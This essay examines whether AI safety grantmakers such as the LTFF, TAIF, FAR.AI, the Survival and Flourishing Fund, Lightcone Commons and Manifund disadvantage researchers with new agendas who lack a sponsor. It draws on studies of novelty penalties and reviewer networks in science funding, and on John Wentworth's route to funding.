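How reassuring this is depends on timing. A researcher who spends two years on a mentor's project before pursuing their own idea has lost two years, but may pursue it much better. Others will lose interest in their idea, perhaps because they learned why it wouldn't work or picked up their mentor's taste. The success stories do not show how often each outcome happens.

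### Why published grants cannot settle it

The LTFF published only the applications it accepted. Without the others, we can't tell much from the number of originators among its grantees about whether it funded too few.

The LTFF's published grants don't show how likely originators were to get funding, because that depends on how many applied. The fund approved 263 of 878 applications in the year to March 2023. If 26 of those grants had gone to originators and 87 originators had applied, their success rate would have been 30%, the same as everybody else's. If 300 had applied, it would have been 9%, compared with 41% for the rest. If only 40 had applied, it would have been 65%, compared with 28% for the rest.

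Even the success rates would not be enough, because originators' applications might be better or worse on average. A proper test would need a measure of quality that didn't depend on the grantmaker's opinion, such as what rejected applicants went on to produce. That measure would also be biased, since a rejection can prevent the work.

Rejected originators cannot easily supply the missing information themselves. A manager acknowledged in 2023 that the LTFF rarely gave rejected applicants feedback, so they would usually not know whether the managers disliked the idea, doubted the applicant or had run out of money. Managers were also reluctant to criticise individual applications in public, because it might look like "punching down" and would make applying riskier than applicants had expected. One manager warned rejected applicants that the fund had very likely made mistakes and would keep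 making them, and encouraged those still excited about a project to continue in their own time or look for money elsewhere.

A member of the public asked the LTFF to publish the real applications it would have funded with more money, ideally with their scores. A manager replied by asking whether a description without identifying details would be enough, and offered a fictional one. Publishing the real applications might have helped those applicants find other donors, but it would still have left out the proposals that managers had scored poorly. Researchers with new agendas whom the managers had misjudged would mostly be in that group.

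Some people with unusual research ideas never apply for funding, so they don't appear in records of rejections. In a rough count of about 200 LTFF applications, 50% to 60% of applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, and another 10% to 15% through AI safety and similar programmes. Someone with an unusual idea and no contact with either might not have known the fund existed.

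Lightcone Commons has almost all of the LTFF's applications that applicants agreed to share, and these may provide better data. With the applicants' consent, researchers could ask several outside readers to rate how far each proposal departs from existing agendas, without telling them which ones the fund accepted. They could then publish anonymised success rates for familiar and unfamiliar proposals, with and without a sponsor. The managers' original scores would be even more useful, because greater disagreement about unfamiliar proposals would be direct evidence of the larger error on which the argument depends.

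## What studies of science funding show about novelty and sponsorship

Economists and sociologists have had much better access to academic funders and journals than anyone has had to the LTFF. Some saw rejected applications as well as successful ones, and a few randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Most of this work concerns medical research, where applicants usually already have a job, but it tests several assumptions behind the argument that endorsement favours known agendas.

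### A penalty for novelty or an advantage for the connected

Originators could do badly because of a penalty for novelty, where reviewers score an unfamiliar idea lower than an equally good familiar one. Reviewers could also favour applicants with connections, which would hurt originators only because fewer of them have connections.

A funder's success rates may look the same whether it favors sponsored applicants or familiar ideas. Suppose one funder ignores novelty but approves 30% of applicants with a sponsor and 15% of those without. If 80% of people extending a known agenda have a sponsor, but only 20% of people originating a new one do, the funder will approve 27% of the first group and 18% of the second. Another funder might ignore sponsors and approve the same percentages because its staff distrust unfamiliar ideas. Finding a sponsor would double an originator's chances with the first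 funder but make no difference with the second.

### An experiment with 150 medical proposals

The best evidence of a penalty for novelty comes from a competition at a US medical school. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with the school's administrators to collect 150 short, single-author proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. Twelve winners each received $2,500 and a better chance at a later round of seed grants worth $1 million. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty and randomly assigned each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or what anyone else thought of it.

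A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical subject terms, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of possible pairs of those terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life sciences research. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, about one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score, so evaluators seem to have preferred moderate novelty.

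The researchers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. To make fair comparisons, they had to adjust for the author's publications and citations and the proposal's length and subject, which they knew for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, those scores probably cover around fifty proposals, and the most novel fifth may be only about ten. The most novel proposals may also have been worse on average, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down. Finally, an unusual pair of subject terms isn't quite the same as a new research direction.

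More surprisingly, the randomised part of the experiment found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The gap between the closest and most distant evaluators was about 0.9 points after adjusting for how harsh each evaluator was. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more problems. A proposal therefore did slightly better with an evaluator who was unfamiliar with its subject, although being new to the whole field seemed to hurt it. On this evidence, an LTFF manager reading outside their speciality might have been too generous to an ordinary proposal.

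### Random errors and shared ones

In the previous section's model of originators' chances, grantmakers had no prejudice against new ideas but judged them less accurately. If that were the only difference, evaluators should disagree more about novel proposals than about familiar ones. Boudreau and colleagues looked for this pattern and found that scores were no more spread out for the most novel proposals, or for proposals far from the evaluator's field.

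This fits the model poorly but does not refute it. If fourteen evaluators all make the same mistake, they will agree, so the spread of their scores will not reveal it.

Suppose that grantmakers judge originators as accurately as everyone else, with a typical error of 0.5, but subtract one point from each of them. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the funding bar is 1, about 1.3% of originators would get funded. The earlier model gave the same figure when the typical error for originators was 2 and nobody subtracted anything. One good referee would raise the share to about 9% in that model, but only to about 1.4% in this one, because the referee subtracts the same point as everyone else.

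How a funder combines reviewers' scores could also matter. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that science agencies are too conservative partly because they usually rely on a simple average, and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. The LTFF also averaged scores. A proposal with scores of 5, 2 and 1 from three fund managers would average 2.67 and miss the bar of 2.9, while a proposal with three 3s would clear it. This explanation works best if novel proposals divide reviewers, but they didn't in the medical school competition.

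### What happens when reviewers see each other's scores

Boudreau's evaluators worked alone, but grantmakers often share their assessments with each other. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how this changes scores in two more competitions run by a medical school. One offered prizes of $500 or $1,000 for ideas of up to three pages. The other offered up to $50,000 each for five projects on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. In total, 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals, producing 761 evaluator-proposal pairs.

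After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up and presented as other reviewers'. Evaluators could then change their own scores. Compared with those who saw scores similar to their own, evaluators who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. When explaining their decisions, evaluators who had seen lower scores also wrote more about the proposal itself, often listing weaknesses. Those who had seen similar or higher scores more often just said that they were confident in their judgement.

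The headline figures probably exaggerate the difference. Someone who gives a proposal the top score can see only equal or lower scores from others, and someone who gives it the bottom score can see only equal or higher ones, so the two groups' initial scores differed. Lane and colleagues therefore also looked at only the middling scores, whose evaluators could have been shown either higher or lower ones. In their simplest comparison, evaluators cut their scores by 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a gap well within the margin of error. The gap widened to 0.91 against 0.51 when they compared each evaluator's responses with that person's other responses, but only 305 pairs remained.

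The effect on who won is easier to believe. In 160 cases, the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real opinions. Evaluators lowered their own scores in 40 of these cases, raised them in 14 and left the rest unchanged. In each competition, two fifths of the proposals that would have won on the original scores would have lost on the revised ones.

None of this directly shows a penalty for novelty. Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the projects were. They infer that sharing scores favours conservative projects because risky ones tend to have more visible weaknesses, which seems plausible. The LTFF's managers recorded their votes in a shared spreadsheet, so a manager who liked a strange proposal may have seen a colleague's low score before settling on their own. Asking each manager for a score before revealing the others would take almost no extra effort.

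### Evidence from journals and grant renewals

Some research finds no penalty for novelty. In a 2022 study of manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, Misha Teplitskiy, Hao Peng, Andrea Blasco and Karim Lakhani measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in each reference list were. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. More conventional manuscripts also had an advantage over less conventional ones, and it was larger, at about 16 points. A manuscript could be both novel and conventional if it made an unusual connection while drawing mostly on familiar literature.

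Journal reviewers judge finished work, so they can see whether a strange idea succeeded, while grantmakers have to guess whether it will. Authors may also have abandoned their least successful novel projects before submitting anything. The result is therefore consistent with the medical school experiment, but it makes it hard to argue that scientists dislike new ideas in general. An originator might reasonably conclude that it helps to explain a proposal in terms of work the grantmaker already knows.

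In a 2025 study, Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt examined renewals of more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. They used several measures of risk, including how far researchers had moved from their own earlier work. Riskier grants were less likely to be renewed, and the penalty was larger for novice investigators and in newer areas of research. Independent alignment researchers with new agendas seem to fit both descriptions. However, the finding is a correlation, and risky projects that had gone badly may have deserved to end.

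### Reviewers who belong to the same network

The evidence that reviewers favour people close to them is more consistent. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) covers 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to consider only whether the science is valid, not whether it is important or new, and it does not limit how many papers it accepts. Reviewers therefore have little reason to block a rival, and their taste should matter less than usual.

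The researchers measured closeness by co-authorship. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the manuscript's authors was one step away, a co-author of a co-author was two steps away, and everyone else was three or more. They compared reviewers of the same manuscript to hold its quality constant. For each step closer, reviewers scored the manuscript about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). This is a modest shift in the average, but their model predicts a large difference in rejections, which the closest reviewers recommend 7.1% of the time and the most distant 20.4%.

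Favours between friends can't easily explain the whole pattern. Reviewers two steps away in the network scored manuscripts about 0.09 points higher than reviewers further away, although neither group had much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues think that people in the same part of the network belong to the same "school of thought" and share ideas about which methods are sound. If so, excluding an applicant's friends from reviewing would remove only part of the effect.

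Someone who belongs to no school of thought is at a disadvantage even if every reviewer is honest. If an editor picks reviewers for their expertise, many will come from the largest schools because those schools have the most people. Members of large schools will therefore often get a sympathetic reviewer, while members of small ones will usually get an outsider, and an originator with no school always will. From the decisions alone, this disadvantage would be hard to distinguish from a penalty for novelty.

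The study has no measure of a manuscript's true quality, so close reviewers may have been too kind, or distant ones too harsh. Closeness also explained less than 1% of the differences between reviewers of the same manuscript. Authors could suggest reviewers at the time, and they had nominated more than half of the reviewers who were their co-authors. The main estimates do not separate the effect of being close from the effect of being chosen. This is less of a flaw for alignment grants, because applicants choose their referees too.

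Reviewers also seem to favor applicants from their own institutions when they judge people early in their careers. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe earlier research on a Swedish competition for postdoctoral fellowships in medicine. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that applicants from a reviewer's own institution received an extra 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and a later study of the same competition found a bonus of about 15%.

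### Knowledge and favouritism at the NIH

A reviewer who favours a close colleague may also know more about that colleague's work. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) tried to separate the effects of favouritism and knowledge using NIH applications (almost 100,000, according to a 2013 draft of the paper). Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Permanent members of NIH committees tend to have more influence than temporary ones, so Li could compare applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent.

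Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 2.2%, so a 20% chance would rise only to about 20.4%. Li also found that reviewers closely linked to applicants were better at telling good applications from bad ones. Li measured quality by counting citations to related papers that applicants published soon after the review, whether or not they won a grant. Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

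Li's result is the best argument for listening to people who know the applicant's field, even when they have a stake in it. But citations are a poor measure of what originators contribute, because a paper that starts a new area has fewer potential readers to cite it than a paper in a busy one. If close reviewers steered money towards popular subjects, some of the harm would not appear in the 3%, and might even be counted as a benefit. Li also warned that a clubby field could put off newcomers, who would then never appear in the data.

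Li found that closeness to reviewers helped applicants at the NIH, while Boudreau's team found that experts at the medical school marked down proposals in their own area. The medical school hid applicants' names and had evaluators work separately, whereas NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that these differences might account for the apparent conflict. Experts may be more critical of ideas they understand but also favor applicants they know.

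If that explanation is right, a mentor who praises a student's proposal might have been quite critical of the same proposal if it were anonymous. A grantmaker could easily test this by sending the proposal, without the student's name, to someone working on the same agenda, although alignment is such a small field that the reader might guess who wrote it.

### What happens to protégés who leave their mentor's subject

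These studies cover only the period up to the reviewer's decision. In 2020, Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi examined whole careers, using records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They compared protégés of mentors who would later win a major prize with protégés of mentors who had similar records but never won one. The future prizewinners' protégés were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves or reach a similar level of distinction.

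The protégés who did best worked on original topics rather than their mentor's, and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor. This suggests that a good mentor teaches something more general than a research agenda, perhaps a sense of which problems matter or how to explain a result. It also counts in favour of mentored fellowships, provided that the fellows eventually leave.

But nobody assigned protégés to topics at random. The ablest people may be the most willing to leave a mentor's subject, and they might have succeeded whatever they worked on. Scientists who leave and fail may also vanish from the record early. A grantmaker can conclude that staying with a mentor's agenda is not in itself a sign of promise, but not that a fellow who proposes to abandon it is a better bet than one who wants to stay.

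### Funding people for longer

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives biomedical scientists something like the tenure that Evan Hubinger wanted for researchers with a good record. It funds people rather than projects, for renewable terms that now last seven years. Standard NIH grants are shorter and pay for a specific project.

In a 2011 study, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. Hughes terms lasted five years at the time, and the first review was fairly forgiving. The Hughes investigators produced many more highly cited papers than the comparison group. They also moved into new subjects more often and had more papers that flopped, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

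The institute selects its investigators carefully, and may have spotted promise that did not show in their publications. It also gives them more money, so the freedom to choose a subject may not fully explain the difference. The comparison is more useful for deciding how to support Alexander Turner after two successful grants than for deciding whether to give a stranger a first one, since a stranger has no record to judge. Even for proven researchers, a six-month grant gives little of the protection that Hughes investigators have, because the next application is due before a risky project has had time to fail and recover.

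### What carries over to alignment grants

The applicants in these studies were mostly established researchers by the standards of alignment. In Boudreau's study, applicants had published about 10 papers each on average, compared with about 100 for their evaluators. Ten papers would be an excellent record for most independent alignment researchers. When grantmakers have less evidence about an applicant, connections could easily matter more than they did at the NIH, where even rejected applicants usually had years of published work.

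NIH grants are far larger than anything the LTFF gave to an individual, but the competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied offered prizes of only $2,500 for short proposals, and evaluators still marked down the most novel ones. A grantmaker deciding whether someone can pay the rent for a year may be either more cautious or more sympathetic than those evaluators were.

The number of judges is a bigger difference. Agreement between *PLOS ONE* reviewers was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That corresponds roughly to the weight w that one reviewer's opinion deserves in the formula for references. If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging fourteen opinions, as at the medical school, would raise the figure to about 0.77, while averaging two, as was common at the LTFF, would raise it only to about 0.32. With two raters, a fund's decisions depend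 heavily on who the raters are, so an applicant whose rater belongs to the right school of thought could gain more than the academic estimates suggest.

Reviewers in alignment probably often assess work by their own co-authors, because the field is much smaller than neuroscience. Even in neuroscience, co-authors of the submitting researchers wrote a little over 1,000 of the roughly 14,000 *PLOS ONE* reviews for which Teplitskiy and colleagues could measure how close the reviewer was to those researchers.

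None of these researchers measured how a sponsor's endorsement affects a grant decision. Li and Teplitskiy's team studied ties between applicants and the people judging them, while a sponsor is a third person who speaks to the judge. A sponsor could matter more than such ties, because they can answer questions and promise to supervise, or less, because the grantmaker knows they are an advocate. The hidden-name test suggested earlier for fellowships would work for references too. For a random half of applications, a funder could hide the references until the grantmaker had scored the proposal, then reveal them and let the grantmaker score it again before awarding any money. No applicant would lose the benefit of a reference, and the funder would learn how much references change scores for familiar and unfamiliar proposals.

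## Open applications, nominations and delegated judgement

How much an endorsement helps depends partly on the funder's rules about who may apply and who decides. A sponsor who impresses one grantmaker could secure the grant if that grantmaker controls a budget alone, but may make no difference if two unconvinced colleagues also score the application. Some funders consider only people whom an expert has nominated, so applicants without a sponsor have no chance.

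### Applications from anyone

The Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which replaced the LTFF, takes applications from anyone at any time. EA Funds contrasts this with funders who decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it. The latter approach works well for ideas a funder already has, but EA Funds expects a meaningful share of TAIF's best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. Open applications should therefore help originators of new research directions.

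EA Funds also expects most of TAIF's grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few big successes to justify the rest. In the earlier model, originators had better chances than people on known agendas when originators' quality varied widely and the grantmaker knew that it did. A funder looking for rare successes should find it easier to take a strange but impressive proposal seriously.

However, EA Funds argues for TAIF mostly on the grounds that the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and grants for developing people, but too few new organisations to employ them. Individuals can apply, but someone who wants a year's stipend to prove theorems alone doesn't quite fit that aim. TAIF also started with only about $1 million, enough for about 24 grants at the LTFF's average of $42,000.

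The launch announcement does not mention references. Full-time staff should in principle have more time to read proposals and less need to ask other people about them. TAIF has a full-time head and was hiring a programme officer to spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. If both spent 32 hours a week on applications, and these arrived at the LTFF's early-2023 rate of 90 a month, they would have about three hours for each. The LTFF's nine part-time managers had between one and four hours for each. Two people also know fewer research areas than nine, so TAIF's staff could easily be just as tempted to call a mentor.

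EA Funds promised quarterly reports on TAIF with response times and explanations of some of its grants, the first to be published before the end of 2026. Success rates for applicants with and without a sponsor would also be useful.

### Nomination only

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, chose a much stricter rule for its own grants to academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, as of June 2026, it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had limited capacity to evaluate candidates. Open Philanthropy had given it $12 million for the programme, so FAR.AI seems to have been limited more by evaluation capacity than by money. It planned to launch public calls for proposals soon, focused on particular research areas.

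The rule can make sense. Suppose 500 people would apply to an open programme, 50 of them excellent, and the funder has 100 hours for reading. Each application gets 12 minutes. If experts instead nominate 100 of the 500, including 20 of the excellent ones, each nominee gets an hour. If an hour is enough to recognise nine in ten excellent researchers, the funder finds 18. The funder would have to recognise 36% of the excellent applicants from 12-minute readings to do as well, and it might not, judging by how little the researchers in the TASTE study agreed after similarly brief readings.

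Nomination could still put originators at a large disadvantage. Suppose ten of the 50 excellent researchers are originators and the experts nominate only two of them. The nomination-only programme will fund fewer than two originators. An open programme whose readers recognise 36% of excellent applicants will fund between three and four, if the readers recognise originators as reliably as other excellent applicants. The open programme therefore funds twice as many people with new agendas, although both programmes fund the same number of excellent people.

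A nomination also has more power than a reference. A grantmaker who distrusts a reference can ignore it and read the proposal, but a funder that relies on nominations never sees proposals from people who weren't nominated. Even if its nominees do well, it can't tell whether its nominators are overlooking good researchers.

The four grantees FAR.AI lists all work at universities: UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich. Their projects include explaining the decisions of superhuman game-playing systems and making alignment harder to undo by fine-tuning. Four grants are too few to show that nominators neglect independent researchers, but academics have more colleagues who might nominate them. Public calls would open the programme to people without a nominator, but those with an unfamiliar idea would still have to fit it into one of FAR.AI's chosen research areas.

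Nomination shifts the first round of evaluation to the experts, who do it, probably unpaid, when they decide which acquaintances are worth mentioning.

### A good average or one champion

After an application arrives, the funder has to combine its evaluators' opinions. Suppose two evaluators score two projects on the LTFF's scale from −5 to +5.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
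| Project X | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Project Y | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A fund that averages scores and requires a minimum score of 2.9 pays for Y and rejects X. Suppose instead each project costs $50,000 and each evaluator directs half of a $100,000 budget. A pays for X and B pays for Y. B thinks X is worthless but can't stop A from funding it.

If A and B have only $50,000 between them, A gives $25,000 to X and B gives $25,000 to Y, and both applicants have to decide whether half a stipend is enough to leave a job. The averaging fund would have paid Y's full stipend.

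The two systems also reward different kinds of persuasion. Under averaging, X's sponsor should talk to B, because raising B's score from 0 to 1 would lift the average to 3.0 and get X funded. When the evaluators divide the money, this would achieve nothing, because B would still prefer Y. The sponsor should instead find somebody like A, who might love the project, and can ignore the doubters. This is much easier for an originator's sponsor, if somebody like A exists.

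### How the S-Process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) divides money among evaluators with a more elaborate method called the S-Process. The name is short for "Simulation Process", because evaluators and funders can simulate many ways of delegating the money before they settle on one. For each application, an evaluator draws a curve showing how valuable each additional dollar would be. Funders choose how much money each evaluator can allocate. The software takes the evaluators in turn and gives the next part of each one's budget to the application that evaluator values most at that point.

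Suppose funders A and B each have $50,000 to spend on X and Y, and they take turns spending $10,000 at a time. A values the first $30,000 for X at 5 per dollar and any further money for X at 2 per dollar. A values all $50,000 for Y at 3 per dollar. B also values money for Y at 3 per dollar, but places no value on funding X.

1. In each of the first three turns, A gives to X and B gives to Y, so both projects have $30,000.
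2. In the fourth turn, more money for X is worth only 2 to A, so A joins B in giving to Y, which now has its full $50,000.
3. In the fifth turn, A goes back to X, which reaches $40,000. B has $10,000 left for other applications.

X ends up $10,000 short, although A liked it more than anyone liked Y. The software does not let curves slope upwards, so A cannot use them to show that the first $40,000 is useless without the last $10,000. This works for an organisation that can hire one fewer person, but not for a researcher who can't afford to quit a job for less than the full amount.

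In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned for six evaluators to direct $10 million to $20 million in its main track. Two smaller tracks, on AI's effects on freedom and fairness, had three evaluators each. If they worked their nominal hours, the twelve evaluators could together spend a little less than two hours on each application, about as much as the LTFF's managers. That is enough time for one or two people to read a proposal properly, but divided among twelve it leaves only minutes each.

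### Getting past the speculators

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund usually need someone to back them before the panel evaluates their application. The fund guarantees a place in the round only to applicants who have received a speculation grant, an early payment approved by one of its speculators. Speculators are trusted people chosen by Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, and they can remain anonymous.

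More than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had a speculation grant. Most applicants without one never reached the panel, so this figure doesn't show what share of all applicants got one. An evaluator can add an application without a grant to the round, but this rarely happens. If the usual proportion held in 2026, about ten of the roughly 200 applications got in that way.

A mentor who knows a speculator could therefore help an applicant in two ways. A speculation grant makes the panel look at the application, and the money usually arrives within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months. The early money may matter more to an applicant who needs income soon. But speculators have some reason to predict what the panel will like, which could discourage them from backing a project they admire but expect others to find absurd.

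Before applying, independent researchers must also have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts a grant on their behalf. Unlike a mentor, a fiscal sponsor does not have to supervise the research or think it is good. Still, a newcomer to the field has to find one with no assurance of getting a grant. By one informal count, about four individuals received money in an earlier round.

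### What Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-Process with fewer barriers. It doesn't require a speculation grant, and it provides fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. None of them is for references, so an applicant without a well-known endorser doesn't have to leave a section blank.

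Evaluators and funders may still send an application to outside referees later, and an applicant can mention a mentor under "who is involved". An applicant with no mentor could get a glowing reference from a stranger who liked the proposal, or a poor one from somebody they would never have chosen.

Lightcone Commons evaluators no longer have to look at every proposal and can keep to the areas they know. At least one first-round evaluator planned to skip proposals outside their main interests by default. This gives evaluators more time for the proposals they do read, but an applicant's proposal might not be read by anyone suited to judge it.

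Suppose seven evaluators each have a 10% chance of choosing to fund an unusual project if they read the proposal, and their tastes are independent. If all seven read it, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If each has only a 50% chance of reading it, the chance of funding falls to about 30%. A sponsor who got all seven to read the application would therefore raise the applicant's chances by more than 20 percentage points without expressing any opinion of the research.

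Having several evaluators also helps bad projects get funded. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of badly overrating a poor project, and all seven read it, about 30% of poor projects will find a champion. The LTFF allows vetoes, but Lightcone Commons has no mechanism for blocking another person's grant. Limited budgets will prevent some of these mistakes, because a champion has to prefer the poor project to everything else they could fund. But a funder that uses this approach to get more unusual successes will also fund more unusual projects that fail.

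Evaluators' tastes are probably not independent. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, personally selects the evaluators, except those whom funders bring. Of the seven he listed as confirmed for the first round, Habryka and Caleb Parikh had both been managers at the LTFF, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were also on the twelve-person panel in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, so some applicants may meet the same judges at both funders. If seven evaluators are only as varied as four independent ones, the 52% chance falls to 34%.

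Three members of the 2025 panel chose to remain anonymous. This may let them judge more freely, but outsiders cannot tell how closely those three are connected to the applicants.

Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme that used the same technology, chose its evaluators partly for their professional networks. As at the LTFF, such networks make it easier to check on strangers, but people inside them have a better chance of finding an advocate, even if no mentor writes on their behalf.

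Before the evaluators start, Lightcone Commons' staff read every application, label its subject and give it several ratings of one to five stars. A reader asked whether this made the staff pre-evaluators who might steer money according to their own criteria. They could do so without meaning to, as Lane and colleagues' experiment with invented scores showed. Lightcone Commons could let evaluators use the stars to choose what to read, then hide them until the evaluator has formed an opinion, although an evaluator who has sorted applications by stars will already have a fair idea of their ratings.

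### Who pays, and for how much reading

Lightcone Commons replaces the S-Process's curves with ordered lists, in which each evaluator states how far they would fund each project before moving on to the next. Funders can list projects too, or evaluators whose choices they want to follow. When two participants want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $3 million, another has $1 million, and both want to pay a researcher's $40,000 stipend, the first gives $30,000 and the second $10,000.

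Under this rule, each supporter of a popular project pays little, while a project's only supporter pays the full price. An evaluator might also leave a popular project off the list and let the others pay for it. Lightcone Commons admits the rule isn't perfect but considers it good enough.

Habryka suggests that a funder should allow two or three hours for a round if they already trust an evaluator, about ten if they have to choose between evaluators, and about 50 if they want to pick projects directly. Delegating saves time, but the funder then relies on an evaluator who may be relying on a mentor, and the funder may never find out how good the mentor's judgement is.

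New evaluators should expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work initially and another 20 to 30 in each quarterly round. If 1,000 people applied, seven evaluators working 40 to 50 hours each would have about 17 to 21 minutes between them for each application. They have AI tools to help, but they also have other commitments. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported having no time that season to update an annual guide to nonprofits.

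The pay may discourage evaluators from spending much of that time on individuals. They receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, so directing $1 million earns $20,000. An evaluator could direct that million to two organisations or to 25 stipends of $40,000 and earn the same fee. At five hours per application, the stipends would take 125 hours and the organisations ten. Evaluators who care about the results won't think only about their hourly rate.

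The funders are also less varied than the evaluators. Habryka's tentative list for the first round came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving's grants. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies could shrink every evaluator's budget at once, leaving each less able to take a risk on an originator.

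Some people are still excluded for reasons unrelated to their research. Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia or India. An applicant in India replied that independent research there was already difficult and suggested paying for it under a service contract instead of through a grant. Habryka thought this might be much easier and promised to look into it.

### Regrantors and direct grants

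A regrantor can decide without waiting for a panel or a quarterly round. Manifund's 22 regrantors had made about 15 grants each, averaging roughly $15,400. Regranting probably takes the least evaluator time of these systems, because only one person has to be convinced and that person may already know the applicant. It also gives the most influence to a sponsor who is friends with the person deciding.

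Regrantors on Manifund sometimes explain in public comments how they came to trust a project. Joel Becker gave $150,000 in bridge funding to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety research group in Sydney, and was its only backer on the platform. Becker wrote that an updated view of the team was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", especially Nate Rush. Becker had also commented favourably on Sean, a member of the team, and thought that the earlier comment had held up well. Because Becker named Rush, a later funder who hears the same praise from Rush will know not to count it twice.

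Several regrantors can also support the same project. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons and the discussion site LessWrong, raised $238,000 on Manifund. Four regrantors gave $135,000 of this, including $50,000 from Alexandra Bates. Many regrantors would have known of Lightcone already, whereas a researcher with no connections has to work out which of 22 busy regrantors might be interested and then get their attention.

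Lightcone Commons has a similar system of direct grants, in which a funder gives someone a budget to spend immediately. If a direct grantor pays a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka hopes that eventually most successful applicants will get some money this way within one or two weeks of applying.

The refunds could favour familiar projects, though. Suppose two direct grantors start with $100,000 each and spend everything in each round. One gets 80% back each time by backing projects that evaluators generally like, while the other backs strange projects and gets 30% back. After three rounds, the first still has about $51,000 and the second less than $3,000, even if one of the strange projects later turns out to be the best. Habryka encourages funders to refund part of the cost of near misses and to give more money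 to grantors whose choices evaluators later judge highly impactful. For an originator's work, that judgement could take years, so a funder who wants direct grantors to keep backing originators may have to top up the grantors' budgets before anyone knows whether they chose well.

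## How researchers without a sponsor get funded

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth relayed Oliver Habryka's summary of three ways to win an alignment grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Applicants could have a reference from someone the fund's managers knew and trusted. Without one, they could write an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real plan for working on it, or point to public writing that showed the same thing. Few people managed to write such an application, so Wentworth expected most newcomers to get funded through public writing.

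### John Wentworth's public work

Wentworth got his own start roughly that way. He had already posted some research on LessWrong when he quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018. He tried a few things before settling on alignment and the theory of agency. He got his first grant about a year after quitting, and presumably lived on savings until then. When he wrote the guide, he was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and spent about a day on each grant application.

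| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction |
| April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Late 2021 | $50,000 | Six months of general research |
| 2025 | $258,000 | General support for his research |

People in the field already knew Wentworth before the first of these grants. Habryka (2019) noted that he had attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he proposed research directions that excited its researchers. Several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. He was also posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, where several top researchers had commented on them favourably, which Habryka called one of the main reasons for the grant.

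So Wentworth's writing attracted endorsements more than it replaced them. The same was probably true of other applicants. Habryka wrote up five grants to individuals for AI research in that round, and all five write-ups mention testimonials, referrals or a good report from someone who had worked with the applicant.

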